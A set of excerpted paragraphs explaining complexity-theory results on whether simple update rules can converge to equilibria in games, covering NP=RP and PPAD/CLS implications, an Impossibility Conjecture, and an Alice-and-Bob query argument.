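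Biggar and colleagues prove that if such rules were locally tractable in all non-degenerate games, then NP = RP, meaning randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP. In a game with one equilibrium, the rule points straight at it from everywhere. In a game with several, the transitions bend the paths, so from almost every point the rule does not point straight at any equilibrium. Computing the rule's direction at one random point would therefore be enough to decide whether a game has a single equilibrium, which is NP-hard.

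The most general result covers any rule that has a Lyapunov function. If the rule and the function were both easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would become a local search, in which one repeatedly moves to a neighbouring state with a better value. This would imply that PPAD equals CLS, a class of problems that computer scientists widely believe is smaller.

The Impossibility Conjecture is that the Lyapunov function is unnecessary, so that the existence of any locally tractable rule that converges to equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD. This is again the weaker kind of claim. Unless P = PPAD, every efficient rule would fail in some game, but the conjecture does not identify a single game in which they all fail.

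They also show that the usual way of proving such a statement would not work. Suppose Bob tries to find an equilibrium by asking Alice which steps her convergent rule takes at points he chooses. Alice can always answer with a tiny step in a standard direction that shifts probability towards actions with above-average payoffs. Bob could have calculated this direction himself, so he learns nothing. If he runs out of questions before finding an approximate equilibrium, Alice can produce a convergent rule that agrees with all her answers. This rule follows the standard direction within tiny balls around the points he asked about and jumps straight to an equilibrium everywhere else.

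The ring has none of this hardness, since calculating its equilibrium takes only one division per firm once all the payoffs are known.
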